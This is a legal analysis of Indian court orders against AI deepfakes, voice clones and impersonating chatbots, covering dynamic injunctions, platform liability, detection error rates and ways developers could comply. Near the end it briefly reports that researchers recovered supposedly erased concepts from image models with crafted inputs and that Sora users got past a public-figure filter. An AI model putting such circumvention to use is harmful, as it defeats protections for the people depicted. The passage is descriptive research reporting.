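A new imitation of a person has no original. Software can recognise Chaudhary's face or voice, but this shows only who the video depicts, and a genuine interview would match as well. Someone still has to decide four things:

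1. **Falsity.** Did he say this? Only he and whoever was in the room may know.
2. **Consent.** Did he or his agent license the use? A paid advert made with an authorised AI double looks exactly like an unauthorised one.
3. **Purpose.** Is the video selling something, reporting on something, or degrading him?
4. **Parody.** Would an ordinary viewer at that link see that it is a joke?

The answers to these questions for one video do not carry over to the next. A court that finds one AI video of Chaudhary misled viewers has decided nothing about a puppet version of him that reads absurd headlines. Yet the puppet is arguably "similar" to the subject matter of his suit.

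The gap is widest when a public figure wants to disown genuine content. Under the request clauses, the plaintiff can call it a deepfake without a sworn statement, and the platform has a day or two to find a reason to dispute the claim.

Copies of a fake that a judge has already examined generally do not need a new judgment. Warikoo's three Instagram links carried an identical video, so Meta could have matched the other two against the first, and a judge did not need to review the video again to protect anyone's freedom of speech. Extending an order to such copies is the same step that Manmohan took with mirror sites, except where someone reposts the fake to expose it. The dynamic injunction therefore transfers well from films to impersonation, but the dynamic+ injunction does not, because it skips the judgment that each new imitation needs.

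### Are the worst cases easy?

Plaintiffs can answer that hard cases are rare, because most people who seek urgent relief are fighting scams and sexual fakes. Anyone can see, without a judge, that an advert in which a cloned celebrity asks for money is wrong.

This is largely right for scams. The fake Warikoo adverts told viewers to join a free WhatsApp group and promised them incredible returns. He says he never gives buy or sell tips, so the adverts conflict with everything he publishes, and it is hard to think of a lawful reason to run them. A reviewer could decide within minutes. A mistake would also be easy to fix, because a genuine advertiser would have a contract to show. Sexual fakes are just as easy to judge once the person depicted has denied consent.

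The reply is weaker for the suits as a whole. In Sadhguru's case, the clear scams came from a handful of defendants. The 37 YouTube defendants ran channels that presented themselves as collections of his genuine teachings, using an AI version of his voice and image. Some may well have attributed invented statements to him to earn advertising money. But if a follower used AI to dub a real talk into Tamil in his voice, whether he would object may depend on how good the translation is. A reviewer would have to watch the video, find the original talk and probably ask him.

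Chaudhary's videos are an even harder case because they are about politics. The harm he described was real, with people phoning him to ask whether he had made the statements. But a clause covering anything similar to political videos applies to the kind of speech where satire is most common.

The reply supports a narrower clause than the one the judges wrote in 2025. An order could let the plaintiff report sexual fakes, videos that use a false endorsement to solicit money, and copies of fakes the judge has already seen. The platform would remove these within a day or two and tell the uploader why. Anything else would stay up until a court officer or judge had reviewed it. This would have given Warikoo nearly everything he needed. Chaudhary could have had copies removed but would have had to return to court over new political videos, which a court should probably decide on.

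### What the 2026 orders allow

The Delhi High Court was still granting broad extension clauses in April 2026. On 17 April, Justice Gedela, who had ordered the removal of the Balkrishna memes a few weeks earlier, heard the Telugu film star Allu Arjun's case, *Allu Arjun v. Frankly Retail Private Limited* (2026). He gave two platforms 72 hours to remove the listed links, except two that he excluded without explanation. If Arjun found more infringing websites, accounts or content, he could send the details and supporting evidence to the same platforms, which had to block access "immediately".

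Gedela's order goes further than the 2025 clauses in one respect, because it does not cover what happens if a platform has doubts. In practice the platform's lawyers could still come to court, but the order requires it to block first. The requirement of evidence is an improvement on Chaudhary's order, though only the platform sees that evidence.

Gedela also brought back the joint registrar. Arjun could ask the registrar to add newly found infringers to the suit, and could then ask the court to extend the injunction to them. Under Manmohan's procedure, the registrar checked a new address before anyone blocked it. Under Gedela's order, the platforms block the material first, so a plaintiff who only wants it removed has no reason to then go to the registrar. A website that is "not primarily" infringing can ask for a block to be lifted if it promises not to illegally distribute any content over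 which Arjun has exclusive rights. That wording suits a site that streams films but makes little sense for someone who drew a cartoon of him.

In August, Justice Bhambhani refused Janhvi Kapoor a dynamic injunction. Orders in October continued to protect actors, but mostly by covering material that had already been found.

*Delhi High Court protects personality rights of actor Vijay Deverakonda* (Srivastava, 2026) reports that Justice Vikas Mahajan told Meta, Google and X to take down the content that the actor had identified in his suit. He gave shopping sites 72 hours to remove unauthorised merchandise and domain registrars 72 hours to suspend fake websites. Deverakonda also wanted to stop others from using the word "Rowdy", which he associates with his role in the film *Arjun Reddy*, but Mahajan refused to bar the word alone at that stage. If Deverakonda had held an open-ended right to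 report new links, his staff could have tried to enforce that claim against every "Rowdy" T-shirt without asking a judge.

Mahajan also protected Kangana Ranaut, an actor who sits in parliament for the governing party. Thapliyal (2026), in *Delhi High Court Protects Actor And BJP MP Kangana Ranaut's Personality Rights*, reports that he restrained the unauthorised use of her name, image and voice, including in AI deepfakes and false quotes. False quotes can make new links hard to judge. A false quote may be one line of text under an ordinary photograph, with no sign of AI. The decision then depends only on whether the politician said those words, and checking may require a search through years of speeches.

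Kriti Sanon's order of 29 October does more to cover future uploads. Justice Kaurav accepted that she was right to sue because she had already complained to the platforms and they had not responded. Srivastava reports that he ordered the flagged pages down and also barred further upload or circulation of some of the material. His exemptions for satire, news and fan expression matter more for future posts than for the listed ones, which he had already found objectionable on first view. The exemptions give an uploader or platform a specific reason to refuse a takedown request, whereas the 2025 orders offered only "doubt".

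The four orders compare as follows. The last three rows rest on the terms that Srivastava and Thapliyal report.

| Order | Reach beyond the listed links | How a new link comes down | Grounds for objecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allu Arjun, April | Any further infringing site, account or content | Notice to two platforms with evidence; immediate block | The site is not primarily infringing, and it gives an undertaking |
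| Deverakonda, October | Main takedown directions stop at the content he identified | Probably a fresh application | The general right to ask a judge to vary the order |
| Ranaut, October | Ban on unauthorised use, including new deepfakes | Probably a fresh application; contempt for those already bound | The same general right |
| Sanon, October | Ban on impersonation and on further upload of some material | Probably a fresh application; contempt for those already bound | Exemptions for news, criticism, satire, parody and fan expression |

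A ban on future conduct is different from a duty to remove future links. Sanon's order forbids the defendants to post new impersonations, so it legally covers videos that nobody has made yet. But when she sends a platform a new link, the platform has to decide for itself whether the ban covers it. If the platform declines to act, she has to go to the judge, whereas Arjun can skip that stage.

The narrower approach requires more hearings. No judge can examine additions as fast as Abhishek Sharma's list grew. The joint registrar could handle most of them by confirming that a new upload copies a fake the judge has already seen, and refer only new imitations to the judge. Manmohan gave the registrar much the same task in 2019.

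## Directing platforms, domain registrars and internet providers

Most of these orders work only if someone other than the wrongdoer carries them out, usually Meta, Google, X, a shopping site, a domain registrar or one of the two government bodies. The plaintiff seldom accuses any of them of impersonation.

### Why the platforms are in the suit

Pawan Kalyan, a Telugu film star and the deputy chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, is the father of Akira Nandan, the young man in the hour-long AI film. He sued fourteen defendants in the Delhi High Court in *Mr Konidala Pawan Kalyan versus Ashok Kumar John Doe & Ors* (2025). As in Raj Shamani's suit, Justice Arora treated some of the defendants as proforma, which meant they did not have to file a defence. These seven were three shopping sites, Google, Meta and the two government bodies. But she warned that she would summon any of them that took a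 position "adversarial to the Plaintiff".

Making the platform a party has two advantages. If it ignores a direction, the plaintiff can start contempt proceedings directly, and if it thinks a link is lawful, its lawyer can tell the judge before anyone removes it. Arora's warning weakens the second advantage, because a platform that defends its users vigorously could become an ordinary defendant. She did not act on the warning that day, although Google and Meta both argued for leaving some links up.

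In *Norwich Pharmacal* (1974), the House of Lords held that someone who innocently gets mixed up in another person's wrongdoing must help the victim by revealing who the wrongdoer is. Indian judges go further and order innocent companies to remove material. The companies usually obey, partly to avoid contempt of court and partly to keep their safe harbour.

### The safe harbour

To qualify for the safe harbour under section 79 of the Information Technology Act, 2000, a platform must either do no more than provide access to a system that carries or temporarily stores other people's material, or not start the transmission, choose who receives it, or select or alter its content. It must also take due care and follow the government's IT Rules, whose removal deadlines changed in 2026.

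A platform loses the safe harbour if it conspires in or encourages the unlawful act, or if it does not quickly remove unlawful material after it gains "actual knowledge" of the material or the government notifies it. A platform that loses the safe harbour is liable only if the plaintiff proves that the platform itself committed a wrong, such as publishing a defamatory video.

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court read actual knowledge to mean knowledge of a court order. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, companies such as Google and Facebook would have to decide which of millions of requests were legitimate. If a letter of complaint were enough, a cautious platform would delete whatever anybody complained about. The court also held that court orders and government notices under this provision must stay within the grounds on which the Constitution lets the state restrict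 speech, which include defamation and decency.

The Delhi High Court made an exception for copyright a year later, in *MySpace v. Super Cassettes* (2016). A music company had sued MySpace over songs that users had uploaded, and a single judge had granted it a broad injunction. Two judges set that injunction aside. They held that a platform's general awareness that its site contains pirated songs is not actual knowledge, and that the owner must identify the songs and their addresses. They also thought that making a platform screen everything would lead it to censor lawful uploads. However, they did not require a court order. Once the owner sent a notice identifying the files, MySpace had 36 hours to remove them.

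A letter from a record company can therefore trigger the duty to remove material, while someone who complains of defamation needs a court order. Neither ruling settles which rule applies to personality rights. This gives lawyers a practical reason to use phrases like "the copyright of his personality". If a judge accepts the analogy, the star's own notice should be enough. The 2025 clauses that let plaintiffs report new links gave a celebrity's email nearly the force of a copyright owner's notice. If Justice Kaurav is right that personality rights are a bundle of separate claims, whether a notice is enough should depend on the claim, and most complaints about insulting or political fakes would need a court order for each new imitation.

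### The Sahyog portal

Government officials can also trigger the duty to remove by sending platforms notices through an online portal called Sahyog. They rely on the words in section 79 about government notification. X argues that those words only describe how a platform loses its immunity and do not give officials a power to block anything. In its view, that power comes only from section 69A of the same Act, which officials can use only for matters such as national security and public order, and only under rules with procedural safeguards.

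Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court rejected X's petition on 24 September 2025. He held that a foreign company cannot claim the free speech right that the Constitution gives to citizens, according to SFLC.in's *Analysis of X Corp v Union of India Judgement*. *US jurisprudence cannot be transplanted into Indian soil* (Bose, 2025) reported that he also warned against relying too heavily on *Shreya Singhal* and American precedents. The Leaflet's *An exhaustive takedown of Karnataka HC's decision upholding Sahyog portal* accuses him of paying only "lip service" to the constitutional limits on restricting speech.

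X appealed, and a two-judge bench asked the government to respond in March 2026. To rebut the suggestion that it meant to defy Indian law, X told the court that it had complied with 26,641 (91%) of the 29,118 government removal requests it received in the first half of 2025, according to LexisNexis' *X Corp challenges legality of 'Sahyog' portal takedown process before Karnataka HC*. This helps X's case but is less reassuring for users, because it means that even the platform most willing to sue the government seldom refuses its removal requests.

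Bar & Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal* reports that on 22 July 2026 the Supreme Court stayed four cases, including X's appeal and a petition in Bombay by the comedian Kunal Kamra. The stay applies while the court considers the government's request to transfer the cases to itself. The Bombay court then adjourned its two cases indefinitely, and Nagaprasanna's ruling stands for now. LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026) reports that X is also asking the Gujarat High Court to change a direction requiring the company to join the portal.

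The outcome matters less to a deepfake victim than to a journalist whose post an official dislikes, because the victim can rely on a court order, which counts as actual knowledge on any reading of section 79. It could still matter to the victim if the judge lets the plaintiff report further websites to the ministry. The government's blocking rules require officials to carry out court orders, but if the judge has never seen a website, only the plaintiff's description connects it to the order. The official is then close to acting alone, which is what X objects to.

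### What judges tell platforms to do

The most common direction is to remove listed links. In the Delhi High Court's *Anil Kumar Tiwari Anirudhacharya versus John Doe Ashok Kumar and Ors* (2026), a popular Hindu preacher complained of AI videos, including one of him reciting romantic verse. Justice Gedela ordered Meta, X and Google to "permanently take down" everything on the preacher's list and any links he reported later.

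Gedela wrote that the links did not look like mere parody. One was a reel that shows the preacher as a snake, matches excerpts from his sermons to its movements, and ends with him biting a cat. Another account set clips of his sermons to scenes from comedy films. His lawyers offered viewers' comments as proof of harm, including one saying that such people fool others in the name of religion. They also claimed that his meme nickname, "Pookie Baba", was part of his persona and had commercial value of its own. A platform that receives a list of links like this from a judge has little reason to defend the videos.

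Some judges have the platform warn the uploader before it removes anything. Gedela (2026) did this on 23 January in *Mr Akira Desai Alias Akira Nandan vs Sambhawaami Studios Llp & Ors*. By then the Telugu version of the AI film had about 1.1 million views on YouTube. It had been made private by the day before the hearing, but many shorter clips were still up. Gedela told Meta to pass his direction on to the users behind the listed links, who then had 72 hours to take them down. If they did not, Meta had to do it. Meta also had three weeks to give Nandan the users' subscriber details and login addresses.

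This warns users but does not give them a hearing. A user can delete the clip or wait for Meta to delete it, and Gedela did not say what Meta should do if a user replied that the clip was lawful. Some users might have made that argument. The list covers the film and invented romantic scenes, but also a clip of Nandan walking beside a cheetah, which other users had remixed more than 17,000 times. Gedela seems to have known that the method needed work, because he asked the lawyers for Nandan, Google and Meta to help him design a procedure for such cases.

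By July 2026 other judges were also giving uploaders the first chance to remove content. Srivastava's *Delhi High Court protects personality rights of actor-politician Ravi Kishan* reports that Google, Meta and X had to remove obscene content about Kishan within 72 hours if its publishers did not. ANI's *Delhi HC Orders Takedown in Yuvraj Singh Rights Case* (2026) reports that on 29 July Justice Jyoti Singh gave uploaders 48 hours and platforms a further 36 in the cricketer's case. Content could therefore stay up for three and a half days, which does little harm if it advertises an unlicensed jersey but a lot if it is a sexual fake or a scam.

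Orders to disclose subscriber details often cover more people than orders to remove content. In Kalyan's case, Arora left three YouTube clips up because they were not derogatory and she wanted to hear their uploaders first. She also let several Instagram fan accounts remain if their owners added the words "fan account". Yet she told Google and Meta to disclose the account details behind every listed link on their services. Kalyan, the state's deputy chief minister, would therefore receive the details of people whose posts she had declined to remove. She needed some way to contact the uploaders, but the platforms could have forwarded her notice, as Meta did for the fan accounts.

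A domain registrar controls the entry that connects a website's name to the computer where its files are stored. If a court orders the registrar to suspend the name, the address stops working everywhere, but the files survive and the owner can attach another name to them within minutes. Suspension, which Justice Mahajan ordered for the fake Vijay Deverakonda websites, is a sensible interim measure because the registrar can easily undo it if the judge was wrong. Transferring the name to the plaintiff, as the court first ordered in Anil Kapoor's suit, is much harder to undo.

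### A sexual deepfake case

Mahajan used nearly all of these directions in the Delhi High Court's *X And Anr vs John Doe And Ors* (2026). Around October 2025, one of the plaintiffs, two online video creators, discovered that somebody had put her face into pornographic videos, which were spreading across several websites. Anyone who searched for the pair's names was likely to find the fakes. The plaintiffs had complained to Google, but the links remained.

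They sued 37 sets of unknown people and four websites. Unlike most celebrities, they filed an ordinary civil suit rather than a commercial one. They gave the court the videos on a pen drive in a sealed envelope, and Mahajan ordered the court's staff to mask their names in the public record. On 13 January 2026, after viewing the material, he found that it appeared completely defamatory and a clear breach of their privacy. He did not mention personality rights or fame.

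He ordered the unknown people and the websites to stop sharing the explicit images and to take down the listed pages immediately. The platforms had to remove their copies at once, without first giving the uploaders time to act. Google had to drop the specified addresses from its search results, which leaves a page online but stops a search for someone's name from leading to it. That may have helped this plaintiff more than blocking an obscure site. The platforms agreed to disclose the uploaders' details, given the unusual facts of the case.

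Mahajan also let the plaintiffs report later copies, but only of the images in the suit "or identical content". If a platform was unsure, it could ask the plaintiffs, who could then go back to Mahajan. This is much narrower than the preacher's order, and platforms have little to judge because they are comparing one file with another.

The clause on internet providers is the least practical part. Mahajan told the ministry to block the listed websites and to have providers block individual pages on four sites. Most websites now encrypt their traffic, so a provider can usually see which site a customer is visiting but not which page, and can only block the whole site. That may be acceptable for a site that mostly hosts non-consensual pornography, but blocking one YouTube video this way would cut India off from YouTube. People can also get around a complete block by routing their connection through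 another country.

### What the platforms answer

Platforms rarely defend sexual fakes, but they contest the removal of other material, with some success when a judge gives them time. In Kalyan's case, the companies reviewed the links he wanted removed under an order of 12 December 2025. When the parties returned ten days later, Amazon and the shopping site Meesho had removed all of theirs and Google had removed ten of fifteen. Kalyan dropped his complaint about two of the remaining five. Google defended the last three, saying that some of the links were parody or satire and that the captions on these three made clear that AI had produced them. Meta pointed out that the accounts it was defending were long-standing fan pages. Kalyan had cited his fan pages as evidence of his celebrity, which weakened any objection to their existence.

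In Abhishek Sharma's suit, Meta objected that it would have to clean up the internet, referring to his whole list of about 4,000 links. But at that hearing in July 2026 the judge was considering only eight links, ANI reported, and two of them no longer worked. Meta's lawyer described one of the other six as a "paparazzi kind of" post, and Sharma's lawyer replied that it was the AI-altered photograph of Sharma and his manager.

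The reply is convincing for that photograph, because Sharma and his manager knew the picture was false and could say so on oath, while a platform's reviewer could not have known. It does not answer Meta's point about the other 3,992 links, since a plaintiff who is right about one photograph may still wrongly object to many jokes. Three weeks later, at Yuvraj Singh's hearing, the same judge accepted that platforms cannot be expected to decide what is "similar" or "infringing". SCC Online's *From Fake Quotes to Fake Merchandise* reports that her order still lets Singh approach the platforms about future content or use other legal remedies.

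The plaintiffs' stronger argument, though they rarely put it this way, is that a link-by-link order makes the victim do the searching. The woman in the sexual deepfake case must keep looking through pornographic sites for her face, perhaps for years, while the platforms have software that could do this for her. Whether a court should order them to use it depends on what the software would search for.

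### If a court ordered a filter

Suppose a judge ordered a large video site to keep every unlawful fake of one actor off its service. Users upload 50,000 videos showing the actor each day, and 250 of them are unlawful. These numbers are invented, but most uploads about a star would realistically be trailers, interviews, dances and fan edits.

Suppose a site screens 50,000 videos a day to protect one actor, and 250 of them are unlawful. Its detector catches 95% of the unlawful videos and wrongly flags 2% of the others. Each day it flags about 238 unlawful videos and 995 lawful ones, so only about 19% of the roughly 1,230 flagged videos are unlawful. If the site removes everything flagged, it deletes about four lawful videos for every unlawful one, or some 363,000 lawful videos a year.

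A better detector would help, but it would have to be extremely accurate. For half of the flagged videos to be unlawful, it could wrongly flag no more than about one lawful video in 200. For 95% of them to be unlawful, it could flag only one in 4,000. Software is unlikely to reach that accuracy by recognising AI, because many lawful videos now use it, and the file often doesn't show whether the person consented or whether the content is false. The mistakes would also fall mostly on certain kinds of video, such as satire, news reports about deepfakes and licensed adverts made with an AI double.

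The site could have people check every flag. At two minutes per flag, this would take 41 hours of work a day, or about five full-time reviewers for one actor. With a hundred such orders, the site would need about 500 reviewers, who would still have to guess whether the actor had agreed to an advert.

Now suppose the judge limits the filter to files the court has already examined. Assume that 100 of the day's 250 unlawful uploads are copies of those files, that matching software finds 90 of those copies, and that it wrongly matches one lawful video in a million.

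| | General detector | Known files only |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful videos caught | About 238 | 90 |
| Unlawful videos missed | About 12 | 160 |
| Lawful videos flagged | 995 | About one every 20 days |
| Share of flags that are unlawful | 19% | Over 99% |

The known-file filter misses far more, including any newly generated fake. It would still spare the victim most of the searching for copies, which needs no judgement. Its main weakness is that it would also block a fact-checker's repost. That matters for political clips but hardly at all for sexual ones, since nobody needs to republish a sexual deepfake to report that it exists.

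A general detector's flags are also much more likely to be correct where unlawful material is common. If 5,000 of the 50,000 uploads were unlawful, 84% of the flags would be correct. This is a statistical reason for the rogue website test in the piracy cases, because harsh measures do less harm to lawful material on a site that exists mainly to break the law.

The *MySpace* judges rejected general monitoring out of concern that platforms would have to guess which uploads were unlawful. Matching known files also means scanning every upload, so a platform could raise the same objection, but here a judge has already decided which files are unlawful. The European Union's highest court made a similar distinction in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook* (2019). It allowed national courts to order the removal of posts identical to one already found unlawful, and of nearly identical posts if the platform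 does not have to make its own assessment. Mahajan's order does not go quite that far, because platforms have to act only when the plaintiffs report a copy. The court already had the videos on a pen drive, so it could have computed a digital fingerprint of each one and sent the platforms only the fingerprints. The platforms could then have searched for copies without anyone circulating the videos again.

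## Directing the makers of AI tools

A platform can delete a cloned song, but the voice model that produced it still works, and the same user can make another. An order against the company behind the tool would act before the song is made. Indian judges have made a handful of orders against toolmakers since 2024, though nobody has a reliable count. Ritwik Sharma, a law student writing for the Tech Law Forum at NALSAR University of Law, listed 25 successful takedown orders up to 9 February 2026 and found AI involved in 19 of them. He calls the list exhaustive, but it omits five earlier orders described below and doesn't show who the defendants were. They were probably usually similar to those in the actor R. Madhavan's suit of December 2025, which included creators, hosting platforms and domain registrars, according to Hogan Lovells' *Ranganathan Madhavan v. G Filmz Studioz*.

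### Orders against voice-cloning sites

SpicyIP's *[PART I] Synthetic Singers and Voice Theft* (2024) describes Arijit Singh's case as apparently the first in India to deal directly with AI voice cloning. In the Bombay High Court's *Arijit Singh v. Codible Ventures LLP* (2024), eight of the 38 defendants were AI platforms or people who ran or promoted them. Jammable, formerly Voicify, listed voice models under the singer's name and photograph. Users supplied a YouTube link or an audio file and got the audio back in his voice. Another company ran two sites with pages explaining how to turn text or speech into his voice. His lawyers alleged that another platform had a dataset of 456 of his songs that let anyone convert a recording into his voice. Three defendants had made or promoted tutorials.

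On 26 July 2024, without hearing the defendants, Justice Riyaz Chagla barred them from creating or using voice models or conversion tools that imitate Arijit Singh. He told them to remove the links on the singer's list, but struck out wording that would have required them to find and remove any other uploads that infringed Singh's rights. He let the tutorials stay up if their makers cut every reference to Singh, so viewers could still learn from them how to clone a singer's voice. Chagla did not expressly tell anyone to delete a voice model or the 456 songs.

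The order ran until 3 September 2024, and no published record shows whether the sites obeyed it. Jammable stayed in business, and on 15 October 2025 Justice Arora of the Delhi High Court made orders against it in two more suits, brought by the actor Hrithik Roshan and the singer Kumar Sanu. Those suits do not prove that it breached the Bombay order, which protected only Arijit Singh, and a cloning site can fully obey one singer's order while still offering hundreds of other voices.

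In the Delhi High Court's *Hrithik Roshan v. Ashok Kumar/John Doe* (2025), Arora ordered Jammable, a named cloning company, to take down one link and publish nothing else that infringed Roshan's rights. She was harsher with several other listed websites, run by people Roshan could not name. His lawyers said some of these sites let users make morphed images, memes and AI audio of him. Arora ordered the domain registrars to suspend and lock the sites' domain names and disclose who had registered them. The owners could come to court and promise to obey the injunction.

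Less is public about Sanu's case. *Kumar Sanu Bhattacharjee v. Jammable Limited* (2025), a Delhi High Court record of the hearing two days earlier, lists lawyers for two other defendants but none for Jammable. BananaIP quotes Arora's ban on using Sanu's voice or likeness through AI. According to a report by the news agency ANI, carried by LatestLY, she told AI developers as well as platforms to take down imitations and ordered that user data be preserved.

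The widest removal clause came from the Bombay High Court in *Asha Bhosle v. Mayk Inc* (2025). Bhosle, a singer with a career of more than eighty years, sued Mayk, an AI company whose website offered a clone of her voice. Film Information's *HC Grants Asha Bhosle Temporary Relief in Personality Rights Plea* (2025) describes the platform as American. Mayk had received the papers but sent nobody to the hearing on 29 September 2025, and Justice Arif Doctor treated its absence as support for Bhosle's case. He ordered Mayk to take down the infringing material, disclose who was behind it, and hand over all copies for destruction, including copies on cloud servers and in "artificial intelligence, machine learning".

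Those last words seem to cover the voice model. But the clause defines the material by reference to Bhosle's exhibits, and the exhibit about Mayk is a copy of the web page that offered the clone. A company reading the order narrowly could delete the page and keep the model. Doctor could have prevented this doubt by ordering Mayk to delete the model and the recordings it was trained on. Google's lawyer, by contrast, agreed at the hearing to remove the listed YouTube videos. No report shows what Mayk did.

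### Orders against chatbot sites

As early as May 2024, the actor Jackie Shroff sued in the Delhi High Court over, among other things, an unlicensed AI chatbot that imitated him. According to Chambers' *Trade Marks & Copyright 2025* (2025), the court restrained this use of his distinctive mannerisms and style, finding that it violated his personality rights.

The most detailed chatbot order is the Delhi High Court's *Sonakshi Sinha v. Character Technologies Inc* (2026). Character Technologies runs Character.AI, where users create chatbots by writing a description and a scenario, and can upload audio clips to give the bot a voice. Sinha complained that chatbots on Character.AI and JanitorAI posed as her and that some gave obscene replies. On 20 March 2026 Justice Jyoti Singh restrained both operators from exploiting Sinha's identity and gave them 36 hours from receiving the order to remove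 the listed pages, three on Character.AI and two on JanitorAI. The other 19 links on the list led mostly to shops selling saris, other clothes and jewellery.

Neither company had a lawyer at the hearing, because Singh had excused Sinha from sending them the papers in advance. Sinha's lawyers said that users could create the characters, but also that the two companies had "deployed" them. Singh adopted neither account and found that defendants 1 to 17, including the chatbot companies and the sari shops, were all exploiting Sinha's persona. She did not order the companies to stop users from making another Sinha chatbot or to identify who had made the first five.

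In August, Singh restrained JanitorAI again in Khushi Kapoor's suit, this time along with the image site SeaArt. The first order concerned only Sinha, so JanitorAI may have fully complied with it. Justice Kaurav's October order for Kriti Sanon also covered chatbots and voice models, so the court can still restrain AI tools under its narrower approach to personality rights.

### One company objects, and the big developers are missing

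Only one AI company is reported to have contested an order of this kind. Salman Khan obtained an interim order from the Delhi High Court on 11 December 2025. In January 2026 a voice-generation company asked the court to lift it, arguing that the restrictions unfairly hindered its lawful business, LatestLY reported. ARY News' *Salman Khan receives Delhi HC notice* (2026) describes the company as based in China. The exam-coaching site StriveEdge IAS says the company joined the suit late, as defendant 35. The judge gave Khan four weeks to reply and set a hearing for 27 February. No report gives the outcome.

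No Indian court appears to have ordered the developer of a general-purpose model to change the model. Google and Meta train such models and are involved in most of these suits, but as hosts of user posts. Character Technologies comes closest to an exception. It has trained its own language models, but Singh treated it as a website with three offending pages.

### Do the words "artificial intelligence" bind a developer?

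Nearly every order since Anil Kapoor's has listed technologies. Singh's ban in Sinha's case covers exploitation "through the use of technology" and names generative AI, deepfakes, chatbots and face morphing. These words describe how the restrained people must not exploit Sinha's identity. They don't add any defendants, though a plaintiff's lawyer might tell a model developer that they cover it. If a user breaks the order with a picture from a well-known image generator, the ban applies to the user, but the generator's developer is still not a party to the case.

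The developer could be a John Doe, but the descriptions mostly fit other people. Sinha's lawyers defined the unknown defendants as people using her identity "on Chatbot Platforms" or selling goods with it, which fits users and traders. Chagla's clause mentioned "developers", but he meant those working for the defendants already before him. That would cover a programmer at Jammable, but probably not the volunteers who wrote the free software such sites run on.

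English courts have long held that someone who is not a party to an injunction may be in contempt if they know of it and deliberately help someone break it, and Indian courts largely agree. In deciding whether an AI developer is in contempt, a letter to the developer that encloses the order and identifies an account making new fakes would therefore matter far more than the word "deepfakes" in the order. Without such a letter, a developer with millions of users would hardly be deliberately helping anyone break the order.

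### Making, supplying and knowing

A company can be connected with an imitation in several ways, and the orders tend to run them together.

A company that makes an AI tool may produce the imitation itself. When a Jammable user picked the Arijit Singh model, the user contributed only a song, and the company's software produced the recording. A chatbot site does more, because its model composes each reply. Such companies would struggle to claim the safe harbour, because they create or alter the content.

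A company may supply only a general cloning tool, which copies whatever voice the user uploads, and may never have heard of the singer. Chagla nonetheless held that "making AI tools available" that convert any voice into a celebrity's without permission is itself a violation, and Doctor repeated the passage a year later. Taken literally, this would cover almost every voice-cloning product, since they will accept a celebrity's recording unless something blocks it.

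A rule against voice tools in general would be a bad one. Binker Cosen (2026), in *Illusions of Control*, points out that many digital replicas are helpful and made with consent. Apple's Personal Voice, for example, builds a synthetic voice from the user's own recordings. Judges have faced the same problem with copying technology. In 1988 the House of Lords held that Amstrad did not authorise piracy by selling a double cassette deck, although buyers could plainly use it for that. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that the file-sharing company Grokster could be liable because it had promoted its software for infringement. Chagla's order is easy to defend under *Grokster* because the sites had advertised Arijit Singh's voice by name, with his photograph or step-by-step instructions. Chagla therefore did not need the broader rule.

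A company may also know of a particular misuse. An operator that learns that a page offers a clone of a particular singer, and leaves the page up, is in much the same position as MySpace would be after a record company sent it the address of a pirated song. Such knowledge seems the fairest basis for orders against general-purpose developers. The duty would begin with a specific notice and extend to the same account, model or page, but the developer would not be responsible for everything a user might type.

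Binker Cosen worries that control over a replica gradually passes from the person to the company that hosts it, and that the law intervenes after this has happened. This concern is stronger for people who never consented, such as Arijit Singh, who had no account through which he could withdraw his voice.

### What a developer could do to comply

Apart from the destruction clause in Doctor, the orders mostly require operators to remove pages and stop the conduct at issue, and leave the method to them. Each of the several methods catches a different kind of misuse.

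The simplest measure is a name filter, which checks the user's request, or the title and description of a new chatbot, against a list of protected people before the model answers. It would have stopped a character called Sonakshi Sinha. It fails when the user misspells the name, describes the person by their films or uploads a photograph without a name. It can also block requests about other people with the same name, since many men are called Abhishek Sharma. In its March 2025 safety document on GPT-4o's image generator, OpenAI wrote that it would let users depict adult public figures but would let those figures opt out. A court could add a plaintiff to a list like that with a one-sentence order. But filters don't always work. OpenAI meant its video app Sora to block living public figures who had not agreed to be depicted, yet soon after the app's launch in autumn 2025 users produced clips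 of the actor Bryan Cranston. OpenAI expressed regret and tightened the filter.

A second method checks the uploaded face or voice. The software converts it into a string of numbers and refuses the job if the numbers are too close to those of a protected person. The cloning company ElevenLabs blocks some high-risk voices this way. This catches users who don't type a name, but the company has to hold biometric data on everyone it protects, and errors add up as the list grows. If the software wrongly matched two different voices once in 10,000 comparisons, one innocent upload in 10,000 would be refused with one protected singer on the list, but about one in 20 with 500.

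Consent checks shift the burden to the user, who must read out a random sentence so that the company can compare the live recording with the sample to be cloned. This protects ordinary people as well as celebrities, since nobody needs to be on a list. Consumer Reports tested six voice-cloning products in March 2025 and found that four, including ElevenLabs, had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. Users only had to tick a box saying that they had the right to clone the voice. Even a proper check can fail if someone uses a clone made with one tool to read out the sentence required by another.

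Removing a person from a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, sounds like the most thorough option, but it can be circumvented. The developer trains the model further until the person's name no longer produces their face. In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Pham and colleagues examined seven such methods for image models and recovered the supposedly erased material from all of them, using specially constructed inputs and without altering the weights.

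A modern cloning model can copy a singer who was never in its training data. WIPO says that tools such as Jammable need only a few seconds of audio to clone a voice with up to 95% accuracy, though it is unclear what that percentage measures. Deleting the 456 songs would therefore not have protected Arijit Singh from a newer tool. The developer has to train the model not to copy his voice even when a user supplies a recording of it. Kim and colleagues did this for selected speakers in *Do Not Mimic My Voice* (2025), and their model still copied other voices well. A developer using their method would need recordings of each voice the model is meant to forget.

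Provenance marks can show which tool made an imitation, though they do not prevent it. A developer can attach signed information to the file or hide a pattern in the sound or image. This would help a plaintiff prove which company to sue. Attached information often disappears when someone uploads the file to social media. In October 2025 *The Washington Post* put a marked Sora video on eight platforms, and only one told users that it was artificial. Hidden patterns last better, but they can identify only the tools that add them.

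Account records matter once an imitation gets past the other checks. If the operator keeps the login, the upload and the payment details, a court can order it to identify who made a given clip. The reported instruction to preserve user data in Kumar Sanu's case suggests that Arora had this in mind. The drawback is that the company must store what every user makes, though most users have done nothing wrong.

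### A singer's voice on a website and on a laptop

A fan might make a model of a singer's voice and put it on a hosted site, where visitors pay to hear her sing whatever they like. A judge can order the operator to delete the model and the recordings used to make it, refuse new models under her name, check new uploads against her voice and disclose who uploaded the first model. The operator can do all of this within days. If the operator is abroad and ignores the order, the judge can order internet providers in India to block the site.

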